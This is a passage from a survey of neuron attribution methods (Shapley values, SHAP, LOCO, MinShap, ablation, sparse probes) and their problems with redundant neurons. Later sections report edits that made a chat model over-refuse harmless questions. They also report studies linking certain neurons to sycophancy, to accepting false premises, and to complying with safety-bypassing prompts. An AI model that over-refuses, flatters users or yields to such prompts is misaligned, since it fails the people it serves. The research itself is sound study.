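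Catav, Ernst and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance*, show the same reversal with features of a dataset. Their outcome is "yes" when $f_1$ and at least one of $f_2$ and $f_3$ are true, and $v$ is the mutual information between a set of features and the outcome. The Shapley values are 0.65 for $f_1$ and 0.15 for each of the others. When three extra copies of $f_1$ are added to the data, $f_1$ and its copies score 0.15 each, while $f_2$ and $f_3$ rise to 0.18 and become the top features. Catav and colleagues point out that if a biologist suspects some mechanism causes a disease and measures many proteins related to it, each protein seems less important as more of them are measured.

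Copies can also change the scores of neurons that have no copies. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) derive this in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* for a dataset in which a third feature duplicates the second. Applied to the "both" network without a copy, their formulas give A and B ½ each. If C is an interchangeable copy of B, the output depends on A being present together with either B or C. A's score then rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. B and C now total ⅓, so adding up the copies' scores doesn't recover B's original ½. Kumar and colleagues argue that there is no obvious rule for whether two closely related features should count as one player or two.

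In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require that when one feature becomes redundant with another, merging the two should leave the explanation essentially unchanged. They report that SHAP fails this test. For the eleven neurons, merging the duplicates into one player would give the sensible scores of 0.7 and 0.3. However, the experimenter would have to know which neurons to merge, and in trained networks the overlap is usually partial.

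### SHAP on a classifier trained on activations

The calculations above all involve ablating neurons inside the network, whereas SHAP usually measures how much each input contributed to one prediction of a given model. To apply it to neurons, researchers can train a classifier to predict a behaviour from activations and then run SHAP on that classifier. The resulting scores describe the classifier, and this method removes nothing from the network.

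A classifier can't run with an input missing, so SHAP needs a rule for filling the gaps. *Interventional* SHAP, also called marginal SHAP, fills them with values from other examples, whether or not these fit the inputs that are present. *Conditional* SHAP, also called observational, uses only values that occur together with the present inputs. For a classifier $f$ and an example $x$, the two rules are

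$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of missing inputs. The rules agree if the inputs are independent, but duplicates are as far from independent as possible.

Suppose a linear classifier has weight 1 on neuron A and weight 0 on neuron B, and the two neurons always have the same activation. The cue is present in half of all examples, so both activations average 0.5. On an example with the cue, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average, and this 0.5 is the credit to divide between the neurons.

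| Inputs that are present | Interventional $v$ | Conditional $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0.5 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of A** | **0.5** | **0.25** |
| **Score of B** | **0** | **0.25** |

Interventional SHAP gives A all the credit because B has no weight, while conditional SHAP gives each neuron half because B's value is as informative as A's. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek et al., 2020) gives the interventional SHAP value in a linear model as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the weight times the input's value minus its average.

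They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In one, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, and set the top features to their averages one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking, because conditional SHAP also credits features that the model doesn't use. In the other, they simulated patients' responses to a drug as the sum of 40 genes' activity plus noise, and tried to find those 40 among 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40, because the trained model used only some genes from each correlated group.

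The loan experiment edited inputs of the model that SHAP explained, so its apparent support for using interventional SHAP to plan edits may not carry over to neurons. When SHAP explains a classifier trained on activations, the edits are made to the network, which may use different neurons from the classifier. Suppose the network reads the cue only from B, and A's write vector is zero. The classifier can still put all its weight on A, because any weights on A and B that add up to 1 predict equally well. Interventional SHAP would then give A full credit, even though removing A has no effect on the network. Conditional SHAP would give half to each neuron and so at least include B, but it would give the same answer if the network used only A.

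How the classifier divides weight between the copies depends on how it is trained. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) notes that a random forest may use two duplicates equally often, while lasso, a linear method with an L1 penalty, may use only one.

Both rules also have practical problems. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that conditional SHAP gives every input the same score, whatever the model does, if each input value occurs only once in the data, as is likely with finely measured activations. Fixing any one input then leaves only the example itself, so the first input in an order gets all the credit, and each input comes first equally often. Averaging over nearby examples avoids this, but the scores then depend on how near an example must be to count. In the paper's model of diabetes progression, seven of the ten features had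 no weight, yet conditional SHAP gave them nonzero scores.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) explains that interventional SHAP is much simpler to estimate. However, it tests the classifier on impossible inputs, such as A active and B inactive when the two always agree. A linear classifier handles these inputs predictably, but a more flexible one may not, because it wasn't trained on them. Kumar and colleagues add that KernelSHAP, a widely used version, is defined as conditional but in practice samples the missing inputs independently of the others. The "SHAP values" that two papers report for neurons may therefore measure different quantities.

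### Four cases from statistics

Statisticians often define $v$ in another way, by fitting a new predictor to every subset of the features and measuring how well it does. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, compare Shapley values of this kind with LOCO ("leave out covariates"), the loss in predictive accuracy when one feature is missing. This is leave-one-out with refitting. They consider an outcome that depends on $d$ features,

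$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \gamma X_3 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise, and ask how important $X_1$ is. Each feature has variance 1, and the features are either independent or identical.

| Case | Coefficients | Features | LOCO for $X_1$ | Shapley value for $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Independent | β² | β² |
| 2 | β ≠ 0, γ = 0 | Identical | 0 | β²/d |
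| 3 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Independent | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | β = 0, γ ≠ 0 | Identical | 0 | γ²(d − 1)²/d |

In case 2, only $X_1$ affects the outcome, but its Shapley value is close to zero when there are many copies. In case 4, $X_1$ has no effect on the outcome, but its Shapley value can be large.

The value in the last row corrects the printed value, γ²d², which violates the efficiency axiom. When all the features equal the same variable $X$, the outcome is $\gamma(d-1)X + \varepsilon$. Any one feature explains a variance of γ²(d − 1)², and further features add nothing. The scores of all $d$ features must add up to this variance, and by symmetry each gets an equal share, γ²(d − 1)²/d. With 11 features and γ = 1, the total is 100 and each share is about 9.1, whereas the printed formula would give each feature 121. The objection still holds, since 9.1 is a high score for a feature with a coefficient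 of zero.

Verdinelli and Wasserman also question whether axioms for sharing money suit the measurement of importance. Efficiency requires contributions to add up to the total, which is unnatural when features interact. A LOCO score is an increase in prediction error, but it's unclear what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. They also ask why a feature's score should depend on how it performs in every possible submodel, when most submodels predict badly. This last objection is especially strong for ablation. A neuron is equally likely to return at any point in the random order, so about half the time more than half of the other neurons are still missing. Much of its score may come from a network too damaged to show the behaviour.

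Equal sharing has a reasonable defence. Verdinelli and Wasserman quote a 2020 paper by Williamson and Feng, which points out that earlier measures would give two interchangeable predictors zero each, while Shapley values give both the same positive score. A small positive score is more useful than zero to someone looking for neurons to edit, because it keeps the duplicates as candidates.

How much this helps depends on the number of copies. In the example with ten duplicates, an estimate from 100 random orders would give each one a score of about 0.07, with a standard error of 0.02, so they would probably stand out from irrelevant neurons. With 100 duplicates, each would come first among them about once in 100 orders on average, and would have a 37% chance of never coming first and so getting an estimated score of exactly zero.

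Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend a version of LOCO that divides the score by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model this recovers the squared coefficient, but for exact duplicates it means dividing zero by zero. They consider this the right outcome because no one can tell from the data which of several identical features matters. With a neural network, an experimenter can learn more by intervening on one copy at a time. Verdinelli and Wasserman also suggest scoring groups, starting with one feature and adding whichever remaining feature is most correlated with the group. An experimenter who applied this to the ten duplicates by ablation would see a loss of zero for groups of one to nine and a loss of 0.7 for the group of ten.

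### Using the smallest or largest contribution

*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) keeps the random orders but takes each feature's smallest contribution instead of its average. The paper's example is a chain in which $X_2$ is $X_1$ plus noise, $X_3$ is $X_2$ plus noise, and the outcome is $X_3$ plus noise. Once $X_3$ is known, the other two add nothing. $X_1$ and each noise term have variance 1, and the table gives the variance that each feature explains when it joins.

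| Order | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Average (Shapley)** | **0.33** | **0.83** | **1.83** |
| **Minimum (MinShap)** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

The Shapley value of $X_2$ is well above zero although the feature is superfluous, and MinShap corrects this. The correction relies on null monotonicity, the condition that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Under this condition, MinShap is zero exactly when the leave-one-out (LOCO) score is zero, so the two methods would select the same features if $v$ were known perfectly. Zheng and Raskutti argue that MinShap is more reliable with limited data. Across 100 simulations of a mostly linear model, they compared the features selected in each pair of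 runs. With MinShap, an average of 98% of the features selected in either run were selected in both, compared with 71% with LOCO. In a more strongly nonlinear model, the figures were 78% and 74%.

Zheng and Raskutti suggest that MinShap could extend to network components, though they focus on selecting dataset features. They warn that the null monotonicity condition may fail when components interact nonlinearly, back each other up strongly or behave differently under ablation. The "both" network violates this condition because A adds nothing on its own but is decisive once B is present. A's smallest contribution is zero, so MinShap would label an essential neuron redundant. Even where the condition holds, MinShap gives all ten duplicates zero, so it finds neurons without a substitute but misses a group that matters collectively.

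Catav and colleagues instead use the largest contribution to any subset as the score. Duplication doesn't change this score, so each of the ten duplicates gets 0.7 and ranks above the separate neuron, which gets 0.3. However, the scores no longer add up to the total effect, and they don't show that one duplicate would be enough to produce the 0.7.

In the two-neuron networks, the smallest contribution is 0 and the largest is 1 in both versions, so these values can't be used to tell the versions apart. The versions differ in the subset at which the largest contribution occurs, which Catav and colleagues recommend inspecting. In the "either" version, A contributes most when B is absent, while in the "both" version, it contributes most when B is present.

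### Gradients and saturation

Scoring neurons with gradients takes much less computation. The gradient is the rate at which the output changes with small changes in a neuron's activation, and a single backward pass through the network computes it for every neuron. Multiplying the gradient by the activation gives a rough estimate of how zeroing the neuron would change the output.

The estimate fails when the output has *saturated*, meaning that small changes in its inputs no longer affect it. Suppose the "either" network's output rises gradually, equal to A + B up to a maximum of 1. With both neurons at 1, the sum is 2, so a small change in either neuron has no effect. Both gradients are zero, although the two neurons produce the entire output. In a gradual "both" network, whose output is A + B − 1 when that is positive, both gradients are 1. Gradient scores therefore match leave-one-out scores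 in these examples.

But a neuron can have a zero gradient without having a spare copy. If a single neuron with activation 2 drives an output that stops rising at 1, the gradient with respect to that neuron is zero, yet removing the neuron takes the output from 1 to 0. Probabilities saturate in a similar way. For a choice between two words, the slope of the probability with respect to the difference in their scores is $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. Using gradients of the scores instead avoids the saturation of probabilities.

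Integrated Gradients, another method that Sarpong and Commey review, handles saturation by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline, such as all activations at zero, to the actual activations. In the gradual "either" network, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so A and B each score ½. In the "both" network, the gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so each again scores ½. Averaging gives A and B the credit they lose when the gradient is measured only at saturation, but, like the Shapley value, it doesn't distinguish a spare neuron from an essential one.

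## Do the neurons with the highest attribution scores matter when they are removed?

Attribution scores are useful for editing a network only if removing the high-scoring neurons affects its behaviour. Before researchers applied Shapley values to large image networks, many singled out neurons that respond selectively to one class of image, such as dogs. Ablation tests showed that this selectivity was a poor guide to which neurons matter.

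### Class selectivity

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, computed a selectivity index for each unit,

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 on dogs and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The researchers then zero-ablated each unit and recorded how much the network's test error grew.

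A unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it caused. In a small network that reads handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. In a CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing the more selective filters tended to do less damage. Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Scoring units by mutual information gave similar results.

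One reason for caution is that the researchers averaged the damage over all classes, which can hide the loss of a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) confirmed that removing one unit has little effect on overall accuracy, but found significant damage to some classes. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also found that the effects differed between classes, and some classes improved after an ablation. That study attributes the network's general robustness to features that several units represent redundantly.

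Ablation is also limited because it removes a neuron from a network that was trained with that neuron present, as *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) points out. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead penalised selectivity during training, and found that networks could do without most of it and sometimes performed better. But in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), penalising selectivity from the start made the network significantly worse, while starting the penalty at epoch 5 (after a few passes through the training data) made little difference. Selective units may therefore help a network learn early in training and be dispensable later.

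### How Neuron Shapley scores filters

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) scores filters by estimating their Shapley values from the effects of removing them. The function $v$ measures the network's performance, such as its accuracy, when the removed filters are mean-ablated and the network is not retrained. The main network was Inception-v3, which has 17,216 filters before its final layer.

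1. Put all the filters in a random order.
2. Start with the intact network, ablate the filters one after another in that order, and record how much performance drops each time.
3. Stop once performance falls below a threshold, and count the remaining filters' contributions as zero. This is the *truncation* step.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the results for each filter. Keep a confidence interval for every filter, and continue sampling only those whose interval still contains the score of the 100th-ranked filter.

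The fourth step borrows from the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must decide which slot machines are worth further trials. It concentrates the computation on filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. In a smaller network, this cut the number of samples to 8.7% of what plain sampling needed and gave almost the same ranking. Running the method on Inception-v3 still took 21 hours on 100 machines.

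Using mean ablation may have affected the scores. Morcos and colleagues found mean ablation more damaging than zero ablation in their CIFAR-10 networks. The choice seems to matter less for neuron groups selected by attribution in language models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found these groups about equally necessary under mean and zero ablation.

Ghorbani and Zou report that removing about 10% of the filters at random ruins Inception-v3. Because of truncation, almost every contribution they recorded therefore came from a network with at least 90% of its filters still running. To see how these scores treat spare copies, suppose for simplicity that the network works until a tenth of the filters are gone and then fails completely, and consider two pairs of filters like those in the earlier examples.

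- In an "either" pair, performance drops by $x$ only when both filters are gone. Both fall within the first tenth in 1% of orders, and each is the second to go in half of those, so each scores $0.005x$.
- In a "both" pair, performance drops by $x$ as soon as one filter is gone. Each filter is in the first tenth and ahead of its partner in 9.5% of orders, so each scores $0.095x$.

In the two-neuron networks, both kinds of neuron scored ½, but here the essential filter scores 19 times as much as the spare one. In a network this fragile, a high Shapley value is good evidence that no other filter can readily replace the one scored. A filter can score low because another filter carries the same signal, so a low value is poor evidence that the signal is unimportant.

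### What happened when Ghorbani and Zou removed the top filters

Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters did not change its accuracy. So a network can depend heavily on about a thousandth of its filters even though removing most small sets of filters does not affect it.

They also looked for filters that matter for one class. They measured performance by the network's success rate on that class, and excluded the 20% of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For each of four classes (carousel, zebra, police van and dumbbell), removing the top 40 filters destroyed most of the network's ability to recognise the class but left its overall accuracy intact. One of the important zebra filters responds to diagonal stripes.

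Leave-one-out scores were worse at finding such filters, and so were rankings by the size of a filter's weights or response. One likely reason is that filters overlap, and leave-one-out gives a score of zero to any filter that other filters can fully replace. Another likely reason is that Ghorbani and Zou scored each class on only 25 images. Removing one filter could change the success rate only in steps of 4 percentage points, so many filters must have tied at zero.

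The closest competitor was *neuron conductance*, which extends Integrated Gradients to neurons inside a network. The table compares the two methods.

| Test | Neuron Shapley | Conductance |
|---|---|---|
| Carousel recognition after removing the top 10 class filters | 20% | 64% |
| Carousel recognition after removing the top 20 class filters | 8% | 40% |
| Face classifier's average accuracy after repair (84.9% before) | 91.7% | 88.7% |
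| Inception-v3's accuracy after filter removal to block an attack (74% before) | 67% | 53.2% |

The face classifier labels people as male or female. It was 98% accurate on the celebrity photographs it was trained to classify, but 54.7% accurate on Black women in PPB, a test set with equal numbers of Black and white women and men. Ghorbani and Zou used Shapley values to score each of the network's 2,976 filters by its contribution to accuracy on PPB, then removed those with the most negative scores, which were lowering accuracy. Accuracy on Black women rose to 81.9% on images not used in the scoring, and accuracy on the celebrity photographs fell only a little. A repair that scored filters by conductance instead removed 105, far more than the Shapley repair.

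The attack in the last row makes tiny changes to an image so that the network classifies it as whatever the attacker chooses. After Ghorbani and Zou removed the 16 filters that contributed most to the attack, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 0.1%. But they acknowledge that an attacker who knows which filters are gone can design a new attack that works, so the network is still vulnerable.

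Each of these results comes from removing a set of filters. The drop from 74% to 38% averages 3.6 points for each of the ten filters, but each filter may have contributed separately, or several may have been redundant, so that removing only one of them would have had little effect. The face repair likewise is no evidence that a single filter caused the errors on Black women.

### Dropout and regularisation

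Ghorbani and Zou trained a second face classifier with 50% dropout. Its filters had Shapley values closer to zero, and removing the high-scoring ones damaged it less, although removing the top 30 still ruined it. They presume that dropout made the filters more redundant, which would fit the way Shapley values split credit among copies, but they didn't measure the redundancy.

The network with dropout also tolerated the loss of nearly half its filters when the lowest-scoring ones were removed first. Morcos and colleagues had given a reason to expect such a limit, which is that training encourages only as many copies of a signal as the dropout rate requires. In their digit classifiers, trained with dropout rates of 10% to 30%, accuracy on the training images hardly changed until the share of ablated units reached the dropout rate. Beyond that point, networks that had memorised random labels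 lost accuracy much faster than networks trained on real labels.

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) examined how regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, affects overlap. Their method, multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, also ablates units in random orders and averages their contributions. It can measure contributions to an output with many values, such as the pixels of an image, as well as to a single number. They trained digit classifiers with 200 hidden neurons in three ways, then removed neurons in order of their scores.

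| Training | Top 40 removed | Bottom 160 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the weights' absolute size (L1) or squares (L2) | About chance level | No change |
| No penalty | 50% accuracy | Slight loss |

With a regularisation penalty, nearly all of the classification depended on a few neurons, and many of these "hubs" helped classify several digits. Without the penalty, it was spread across so many neurons that the network could lose its 40 most important ones and still classify half the digits correctly (guessing gives about 10%). But regularisation doesn't always reduce overlap, because the clones in Doimo and colleagues' much wider networks appeared only with weight decay, an L2 penalty.

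Dixit and colleagues summarise the spread with an index between 0 and 1. If $c_i$ is the score of neuron $i$ and there are $N$ neurons,

$$p_i = \frac{c_i^2}{\sum_j c_j^2}, \qquad D = -\frac{1}{\ln N}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

$D$ is 0 when one neuron has all the credit and 1 when all the neurons share it equally. It can't distinguish neurons that each supply a different part of a behaviour from neurons that duplicate one another. Suppose ten neurons in one network each supply a different tenth of a behaviour, while in another network any one of ten duplicates can supply all of it. Every neuron scores 0.1, so $D$ is 1 for both networks. Removing four of the ten neurons eliminates 40% of the behaviour in the first network and none in the second. Dixit and colleagues say that individual contributions don't reveal whether two neurons overlap, and that finding out requires an analysis of pairs.

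Dixit and colleagues ran the same analysis on Mixtral 8x7B, a language model in which each layer has eight *experts*. Each expert is an entire feed-forward network, and the model uses two per layer for each token. In one early layer, removing a single expert lowered average accuracy, initially 87.8%, by 16%, while removing the other seven did no significant harm. On a set of school mathematics problems, removing the 70 lowest-scoring of the model's 256 experts reduced accuracy by 14%, and removing one of the highest-scoring reduced it by about as much. They take this as a sign of redundant experts, but removing the low-scoring experts together can't show whether they duplicate other experts or contribute little to these tasks.

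In the paper's last experiment, on a network that generates faces, removing a group of filters sometimes replaced one feature with another. Brown-haired faces became blond, and removing the filters for teeth turned open smiles into closed ones. Someone who checked only whether the target feature was gone would count both edits as successes.

### Stable rankings that fail the removal test

Removal tests of this kind take a lot of compute, so people who rank neurons in language models often check only whether the ranking is stable. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested whether checking stability is a good substitute for removal. They compared seven ranking methods in five models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters.

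They use "neuron" for a row of any weight matrix, so their units don't all match the neurons discussed so far. Zeroing a row in either of the two matrices that hold a feed-forward layer's reading vectors sets one of a neuron's two dot products to zero. The neuron's activation is then zero on every input, so the edit amounts to zero-ablating that neuron. Zeroing a row in any of the other matrices sets one coordinate of an attention component or of the feed-forward layer's output to zero.

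For each method, they removed the 30% of rows that it ranked lowest and measured perplexity. If the ranking is right, perplexity should rise comparatively little. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Stability is the rank correlation between scores computed from 8 text samples and scores computed from 128.

| Ranking method | Stability | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked 30% |
|---|---|---|
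| Wanda (weight size times input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
| Average activation size | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| Average of the Integrated Gradients and LRP ranks | 0.945 | 66 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.913 | 830 |

LRP passes the output's score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer. The two most stable rankings were by far the worst at identifying which units could be removed with little harm to the model. They were stable because estimates of an activation's typical size change little after a few samples of text. But size doesn't measure how the rest of the network uses the activation. Shilov and colleagues likewise found that scores based on activations alone were much worse than gradient-based ones at identifying groups of neurons that pass causal tests.

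Because the 8 samples were among the 128, the stability figures show only that a ranking hardly changes as the sample grows, which is weaker than agreement between independent samples. None of the methods found 30% of neurons that could be removed without harm. Even with the best ranking, average accuracy over eight tasks fell from 67% to 39%, compared with roughly 30% for a destroyed model. Overlap between neurons may be part of the reason. If ten neurons carry the same signal and each scores low because the others can compensate for its loss, all ten can end up in the bottom 30% and be removed together.

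Rankings of single neurons can also fail because their individual effects are too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model that reasons through mathematics problems step by step. The typical effect of ablating one of its 250,880 feed-forward neurons was about a quarter of the smallest effect the set-up could detect. Scores from two halves of the data had a rank correlation of 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100.

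Mishra also reports that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. For 50 groups of 100 neurons, the effects of removing each neuron separately always added up to a small improvement, but removing the whole group did harm in 90% of cases. This could happen because the neurons back each other up. The single-neuron effects are also below the detection limit, so a small error shared by all the measurements could produce the same pattern.

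Attribution scores also depend on the text used to compute them. When Mishra scored attention heads by their effect on the final answer, the scores were nearly meaningless, because the model had already stated the answer in its reasoning and could copy it. This is the same saturation problem, but it arose without any overlap between heads. Removing the 40 lowest-scoring of 336 heads left accuracy 27.6 points lower when heads were scored by their effect on the final answer than when they were scored by their effect on the reasoning.

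### Different sets, same effect

Eswar and colleagues also used their rankings to change a specific behaviour. They looked for rows that push a chat model towards complying with harmful requests more than with harmless ones, and zeroed the highest-ranked. In Llama-3.1-8B, this raised the share of hateful requests that the model refused from 49% to 82% with LRP and 84% with Integrated Gradients. Zeroing random rows, with the same number in each layer as in the LRP edit, lowered it to 27% on average, so the choice of rows within a layer mattered.

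These edits removed thousands of rows, roughly 27,500 (2%) with LRP and 6,900 (0.5%) with Integrated Gradients. They also made the model refuse more broadly than intended. Across the hate and crime edits, the refusal rate for harmless questions that merely sound dangerous rose from about 30% to between 66% and 88%.

The two methods chose mostly different rows. Eswar and colleagues compared the top 1% of rows from each method across four models and five kinds of harmful request. Of the rows that appeared in either list, 3% to 6% appeared in both, so each list shared about 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. They conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace" where many different edits work. Some doubt remains because the shared rows might cause much of the effect of both edits. Zeroing only the rows that one method chose and the other didn't would settle this.

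In the refusal experiment, removing one set of rows was enough, and so was removing a largely different set. This kind of redundancy is closer to the "both" network, where removing either neuron ends the behaviour and neither is solely responsible for it. Unlike the neurons in the "either" network, the rows are not spare copies.

The number of successful edits grows quickly with the number of neurons. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to a total, and the model complies if the total is at least 8. Removing any three of them ends the compliance, and there are 120 ways to choose three neurons out of ten. If an experimenter removed one of these sets and saw a clear difference from removing random neurons elsewhere in the network, the result would be causal, but it would not show that compliance is located in those three neurons.

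Yavuz tested this by trying every subset of a chosen group of neurons. The questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone ("which country?"). This usually changed the model's preferred answer from the final one, "Paris", to the intermediate one, "France". Replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never had this effect.

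Twelve neurons have 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the answer rarely required the whole group, and the smallest subset that changed it contained between one and eight neurons. For 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3-1B, two subsets with no neuron in common each changed the answer.

The neurons' effects mostly added up, though to somewhat less than their sum, so Yavuz's groups resemble the example with a threshold. This could also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a small gap between the scores of the two answers, and for 4 of the 13 with a large gap. A larger gap takes more neurons to close, and two subsets of more than six neurons can't fit into a group of 12 without overlapping. Yavuz chose the cutoff between small and large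 gaps after looking at some of the results, so the exact contrast is tentative. The counts also cover only the 12 selected neurons in each case, and sets of neurons outside those 12 may also change the answer.

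## Can a few predictive neurons show where a behaviour is located?

Another way to look for the neurons behind a behaviour is to train a *sparse probe*, a probe with a penalty that limits it to a few neurons. This gives a short list of neurons that predict the behaviour, but the list may be one of many, so it may not show where the behaviour is located. Yavuz found separate groups of neurons that could each change the same answer.

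In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. They reported that a classifier can use fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons to predict whether an answer is false, and that rescaling these "H-Neurons" changes how readily the model gives in to its user. Other researchers have since repeated parts of the study, with mixed results.

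### From sampled answers to a list of neurons

Gao and colleagues built their list in five steps.

1. They asked a model general-knowledge questions from a collection called TriviaQA, sampling ten answers to each. They kept 1,000 questions that the model got right all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without ever declining to answer. This excludes answers that were wrong only by the luck of sampling.
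2. They had GPT-4o mark the tokens that state the answer, such as a person's name, and separate them from filler such as "The answer is".
3. They scored each neuron's contribution at each token. If the neuron has activation $a$ and write vector $w$, and the whole layer's output is $h$, the score is $\|a\,w\| / \|h\|$. A neuron that writes a vector of length 6 in a layer whose output has length 60 scores 0.1. They averaged the scores over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens.
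4. They trained a logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight $\theta_j$ and turns the weighted sum of the scores into a probability that the answer is false. Training minimises
$$-\sum_i \ln P(\text{true label of example } i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|.$$
The second term is the L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. Only the answer tokens of false answers counted as positive examples. Correct answers and filler were negative examples, so a neuron that is active whenever the model states any answer is of little use to the classifier.
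5. They kept the neurons with positive weights.

The score in step 3 measures how much a neuron writes but ignores the direction, so a neuron that adds its write vector gets the same score as one that subtracts it equally strongly. Eswar and colleagues found that rankings based on activation size were very bad at identifying which units a model can do without, so a high score is weak evidence that the neuron causes anything.

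Gao and colleagues chose the penalty strength $\lambda$ that maximised the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. This favours neurons whose suppression does not lower performance on TriviaQA.

### How well the neurons predict false answers

To test the list, Gao and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same number of random neurons. The table gives the accuracy of both classifiers in per cent, with the second in brackets. NQ-Open contains general questions, BioASQ contains biomedical ones, and NonExist contains questions about invented things, such as who makes a medicine that doesn't exist.

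| Model | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
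| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

The chosen neurons did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons, although the classifier was trained only on trivia. The lists are also very short, with about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B and about nine of the roughly 459,000 in Llama-3.1-8B. Classifiers fitted to the chat models also worked without retraining when applied to the corresponding base models, so the signal existed before chat training.

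On TriviaQA, random neurons also predicted false answers somewhat better than chance (50%), which suggests that many neurons carry some of the signal. Beating a random set shows that the chosen neurons are better than average, but other sets of the same size might do as well.

### What rescaling changed

A predictive neuron might have no effect on the output, like neuron C in the earlier example, so Gao and colleagues also intervened. While the model generated text, they multiplied the chosen activations by a factor α between 0 and 3, and measured how often the model gave in to its prompt in four situations:

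- **False premises.** The model answers a question about something like cat feathers without correcting it.
- **Misleading context.** The model adopts false information that the researchers put in the prompt.
- **Sycophancy.** The model first answers correctly. The researchers reply "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the model changes to a wrong answer.
- **Harmful requests.** The model gives harmful help in response to a prompt designed to get around its safety training.

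The rates generally rose with α in all four. The average slope was about 3.0 percentage points per unit of α for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones, so going from full suppression to triple strength adds about nine points in the smaller models and seven in the larger. The increase wasn't always steady. Sycophancy in Gemma-3-4B rose and then fell as α grew.

Gao and colleagues infer that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety, and that hallucination is one form of it. The results for false premises and sycophancy fit this well. The misleading-context test is more ambiguous. Its prompts ask the model to answer from the information given, so a model that relies on misleading context may just be following instructions.

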